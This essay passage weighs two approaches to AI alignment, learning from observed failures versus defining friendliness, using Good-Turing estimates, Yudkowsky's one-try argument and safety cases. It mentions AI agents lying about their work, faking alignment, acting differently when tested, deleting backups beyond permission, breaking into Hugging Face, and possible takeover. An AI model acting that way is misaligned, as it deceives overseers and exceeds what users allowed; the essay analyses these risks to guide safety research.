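There is a simple way to estimate that probability. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and according to Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, it came out of his work with Alan Turing on breaking codes at Bletchley Park. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing. The formula is:

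chance that the next case is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total cases

Suppose developers have recorded 200 failures, including 30 kinds that have occurred only once. The chance that the next failure will be a new kind is then about 30/200, or 15%. To see why, imagine picking one of the 200 records at random and treating it as the latest. It would be a new kind if no other record matched it, which is true of 30 of the 200.

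The formula doesn't include the number of possible kinds of failure, so the estimate would be 15% whether there were a thousand unseen kinds or a billion. The vast number of ways to fail therefore doesn't by itself show that learning from failures is hopeless.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method to help developers decide when to stop testing. After each test, it gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. If a developer checks an ordinary estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough, the estimate may be low only by chance. The new method accounts for this.

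The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions in which people had used AI agents to write software. An AI judge looked for failures, which the researchers then sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that this figure had fallen below 10%, so collecting cases can be a slow way to improve coverage.

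Progress also depends on what counts as a new failure. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could count a failure as new only if the existing repairs wouldn't prevent it. In the example with 200 failures, suppose engineers discover that 24 of the 30 one-off kinds have the same causes as more common ones, so the same repairs work for them. Only 6 one-off kinds remain, and the estimate drops from 15% to 3% without any new tests. This is a good reason to investigate the causes of failures instead of just recording them.

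However, some systems might fail in a different way every time. Li and colleagues created artificial data in which 5% of sessions failed and no two failures were alike, so more testing never reduced the chance of a new kind of failure. A definition of friendliness would be much more useful for a system like that.

The estimate also assumes that future failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the AI and the way people use it must stay much the same. Li and colleagues can correct for a change in the mix of tasks if developers know what the change is and it isn't too extreme. They can't correct for a new model that can do things the old one couldn't. If only the new model can hide its misconduct, the 200 old records contain no information about how often it will do so.

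The estimate also leaves out how much harm a failure does. An agent that wipes out a company's records once in ten million sessions would probably pass every test. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can put a limit on the expected damage if extremely rare failures can do unlimited harm. Coverage is therefore a strong objection to using past failures to predict rare disasters or the behaviour of much more capable AIs, though only a weak one to studying the ordinary failures of current models.

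### Whether a definition is likely to be right

A correct definition of friendliness would rule out every failure at once, including those that nobody had imagined. But suppose the definition has ten clauses, about things like honesty, consent and obeying a command to shut down. If each clause is 95% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

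So the definition has about a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake. To have a 95% chance of getting all ten clauses right, researchers would have to be about 99.5% sure of each one.

Nobody knows how many clauses a real definition would need. Some mistakes would do little harm, as when the AI in the earlier example undervalued one of three goods. A definition could be shorter if it left most decisions to people. But a short definition isn't necessarily easier to get right, as Soares and colleagues found when they tried to meet just five requirements for a shutdown button.

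The 40% and the 15% from the list of failures measure different risks, so the lower figure doesn't show that the list is safer. The 15% is the chance that the next failure will be unfamiliar, and that failure might be trivial. The 40% is the chance of a mistake in the definition itself, which could affect everything done by an AI built to satisfy it.

Failure cases can make a definition more reliable. If researchers tested the clauses against examples and corrected half the mistakes, each clause would be 97.5% likely to be right, and the chance that all ten were right would rise from 60% to about 78%.

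### What tests can show

Failures have a practical advantage over definitions of success because people can observe them. One clear case of an agent lying about its work refutes the claim that its training made it completely honest, but no number of honest answers can prove that claim, since the next answer might be a lie.

Good results are still evidence. If a model failed in one use out of 1,000, the chance of it passing 3,000 independent tests would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A developer who sees a model pass all 3,000 can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%, provided that the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Some risk always remains, as Böhme points out about software that has run for a very long time in testing without crashing.

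OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how useful observed failures can be. The company let some employees use a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access and used those failures to build new tests. OpenAI found that improving the model's performance on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. The company was judging its own model, but this is what one would expect if failures have causes in common. Nobody needed a full definition of good conduct to make the improvement. However, the failures that the original tests missed also show why coverage is a concern.

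People who work on definitions also get feedback, sometimes with less effort. The imaginary building site, for example, exposed a fault in utility indifference without anyone having to build an AI. But a counterexample on paper can only reveal faults in the design as written, not that training has produced something else.

### When there may be no second try

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that learning from failures breaks down just when it matters most. His argument runs roughly as follows:

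1. If an AI that is capable enough to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody will survive to learn from the failure.
2. Developers therefore have to do their training and testing on weaker AIs that can't do this.
3. Whatever makes the weaker AIs safe then has to keep working in a much more capable AI, on the first attempt.
4. Some of the more capable AI's problems will never have appeared in the weaker ones.

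One such problem is an AI that deliberately appears more aligned than it is. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems might first appear after this one. By then, developers could no longer assume that an AI that behaves well is aligned.

Researchers can try to produce dangerous problems early, as they do with model organisms. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if they predicted all the problems that will matter, managed to produce them, and found solutions in the laboratory that still worked outside it. If each step has an 80% chance of success for any given problem, all three succeed about 51% of the time, and the chance of dealing with all of five independent problems is about 3.5%. Like the calculation about ten clauses, this one is too pessimistic if the chances are not independent or if some of the problems would do little harm.

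This is a serious objection to relying on the study of failures, but it doesn't favour defining friendliness instead. A definition, and the training meant to make an AI satisfy it, would also have to be right the first time, because nobody could safely test either on a dangerous AI beforehand. Yudkowsky says he doesn't care which method works. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for perfect friendliness or a proof.

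He also thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares the missing solution to a change that improved neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. This suggests that robust ideas can be very simple and still take a long time to find, which is a reason to do both theory and experiments while people can still survive failures.

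If there is only one try, the least useful research is a long list of patches that nobody understands. An explanation of why a failure happened is more likely to apply to a more capable AI, and so is a principle that doesn't depend on the AI's capability.

The argument is also weaker if AIs become dangerous gradually, as Barnett and colleagues expect. OpenAI was able to respond after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it monitors them in most settings because the incident showed that isolating them was not enough. So a serious failure by highly capable agents did allow a second try, though a failure by a much more capable AI might not.

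### Standards and counterexamples

Nobody can call something a failure without some idea of what success would be. Li and colleagues, for example, treated every session with an original success score of at least 70 as free of failures. A different threshold could have given them a different list of failures. People also disagree about individual cases. If an agent deletes a user's old backups to make room for its assigned work, some people would call this helpful and others would say it exceeded its permission. To settle the question, they need a standard for what counts as permission.

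Researchers can often study failures without first defining friendliness, because a partial standard is enough. A doctor can recognise a broken leg without a definition of health, and people with very different moral views agree that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. Subtler failures, such as manipulation, need a more precise standard, because it is hard to say when ordinary persuasion becomes wrong.

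Definitions also depend on failure cases, without which it would be hard to discover that a plausible definition is wrong. Yudkowsky, for instance, gave up the idea of bargaining from a random dictator because of Cederborg's example of the malicious 1%.

A theorem about language learning helps explain why good examples alone might not be enough. In 1967 E. M. Gold studied a learner that sees sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. A language here is a set of sentences. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses right and keeps doing so. As *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* explains, Gold proved that no learner can always succeed from correct sentences alone if the possible languages include every finite one and at least one infinite one.

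A similar puzzle with numbers shows the difficulty. A hidden set contains the whole numbers from 1 upwards, either to some limit or without end. The learner has seen 1, 2 and 3. If it guesses that there is no limit, and the limit is really 3, no further example will ever prove it wrong. If it always guesses that the largest number so far is the limit, and there is really no limit, it will keep changing its guess forever. Any rule for switching between these guesses will also fail for some hidden set.

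The puzzle becomes easy if the learner also sees numbers that don't belong to the set. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the method. The learner guesses the infinite set until it sees a number that doesn't belong to the set it is trying to identify. It then knows that set has a limit, so it guesses that the limit is the largest member it has seen, and this guess will eventually be right.

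Gold's work applies to the conduct of AIs only by rough analogy. The rule "anything is allowed" fits every example of good conduct, and only an example of bad conduct can show that it's wrong. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved something similar about detecting the false statements that language models make. In their mathematical model, a detector that learns only from true statements usually can't work out whether a language model produces false ones, but one that also learns from labelled false statements always can eventually.

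These arguments do not show that a modest list of failures is enough. The detector that always succeeds is eventually given every possible statement with a correct label, and nobody could collect every possible action of an AI. Gold's theorem also covers an extremely wide range of languages. For some narrower families, good examples alone are enough, so people who already know a lot about the right standard might need fewer bad examples.

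An AI may also be able to behave well without anyone knowing exactly where the boundary is. Karbasi and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that a learner can keep producing new, correct sentences even when it can't identify the language. Similarly, a driver who always stays well below the speed limit doesn't need to know the exact limit. This is encouraging for developers who want a cautious AI, but a useful AI will sometimes have to act where the boundary is unclear.

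### How definitions and attacks improve each other

Cryptography, which Christiano used as a model for his own research, shows how the two strategies can work together. A code can meet an obvious definition of security, that nobody can recover messages in general without the key, and still reveal a particular message. Suppose an investor sends a broker either "buy" or "sell", using a system that lets anyone encrypt a message but only the broker decrypt it. If a word always looks the same once encrypted, an eavesdropper can learn the order by encrypting both words and seeing which one matches the investor's message.

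Cryptographers therefore adopted a stricter definition called semantic security. Roughly, seeing the encrypted message must not help anyone work out anything about its content. This ruled out a class of attacks, including ones nobody had tried. Attackers later found that they could discover some secrets by measuring how long a computer's calculations took, which the definition didn't cover. Researchers then had to think about what else an attacker could observe.

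AI researchers can't copy this process completely. Cryptographers can usually define exactly what would count as breaking a code, and they can publish the code and invite people to attack it. Manipulation is much harder to define exactly, and releasing a superintelligence to see what goes wrong would be too dangerous. The comparison works best for narrow properties that researchers can test in current models, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions.

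### Whether two safeguards fail together

Using both strategies helps most when they don't fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that three of the techniques share nearly all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weak supervisor train a stronger AI. All three might fail if an AI learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer wasn't much easier than producing one.

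Other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, which might expose an AI that only pretends to be aligned. Debate probably wouldn't prevent emergent misalignment, but changing a model's internal activity might. The only weakness that Dung and Mai clearly attribute to both techniques is that what a model learns in alignment training may carry over to new situations in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai describe these theoretical judgements as exploratory, and experiments could change them.

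Dung and Mai compared techniques, but their reasoning also applies to research strategies. Suppose a set of repairs based on past failures and a safeguard derived from a definition each have a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as an AI that can fool the people checking both, both fail at least 5% of the time.

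The two strategies may have different weaknesses. Repairs are most likely to miss a failure unlike any earlier one. Dung and Mai note that a mathematical guarantee can permit a catastrophe if its definition of safety is too narrow. Searching for failures might reveal what the definition left out, and a good definition might rule out a failure that nobody had thought to search for.

### Succeeding without a full theory

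Alignment research might succeed without a complete list of failures or a complete definition of friendliness. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sketched how imperfect methods and some luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover. He suggested that a model that has learned many human concepts might need only a little more training to do what its supervisor means. Developers could also train other AIs to argue that the model is dangerous, check a random sample of these arguments closely, and reward the sound ones. If this produced safe AIs of about human ability, they could do much of the research needed to keep later AIs safe.

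Karnofsky thought there was more than a 10% chance of avoiding takeover even if the AI safety field hardly grew. He compared weak safety measures to a bed net with large holes, which might still keep someone from getting malaria. This is a fair answer to the view that a gap in every known method makes disaster certain. It doesn't show that success is likely, and he offered it as a sketch of what could work.

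Some of his reasons for hope have weakened since then. He thought it helped that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, though he expected this to change, and companies now use much more of it. Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which AI agents repaired failures that researchers had specified, lend some support to another part of the sketch.

### Safety cases

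Developers can use both kinds of work in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

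Suppose a company claims that its coding agent won't change any file without the user's permission. To support this, it has to explain what counts as permission, which requires a small piece of direct characterisation. It also needs test results, a reason to think that the tests resemble real use, and evidence that skilled people have tried hard to make the agent break the rule. It has to show what would limit the damage if the claim were false. A list of repaired failures wouldn't be enough to show that the agent is safe, nor would a definition of permission, because the agent might not follow it.

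The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures in OpenAI's guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, use their own models to look for weaknesses in the systems that confine them, and keep records that an agent can't alter. Most of these measures aim to prevent, detect or contain failures. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. In November 2026, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

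How much a safety case can be trusted depends on how hard people have tried to refute it. A company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to collect evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but both bodies are part of OpenAI or its foundation. Outside reviewers would be more likely to question the definition of safety as well as the test results.

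OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Observed failures and repairs can support most of the safety case for a coding agent that can't do much damage or fool its tests. For an AI that might be a schemer, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on good behaviour, such as an understanding of what the AI is trying to do or a design that gives it no reason to resist correction. Nobody yet has convincing evidence of that kind for a highly capable AI.
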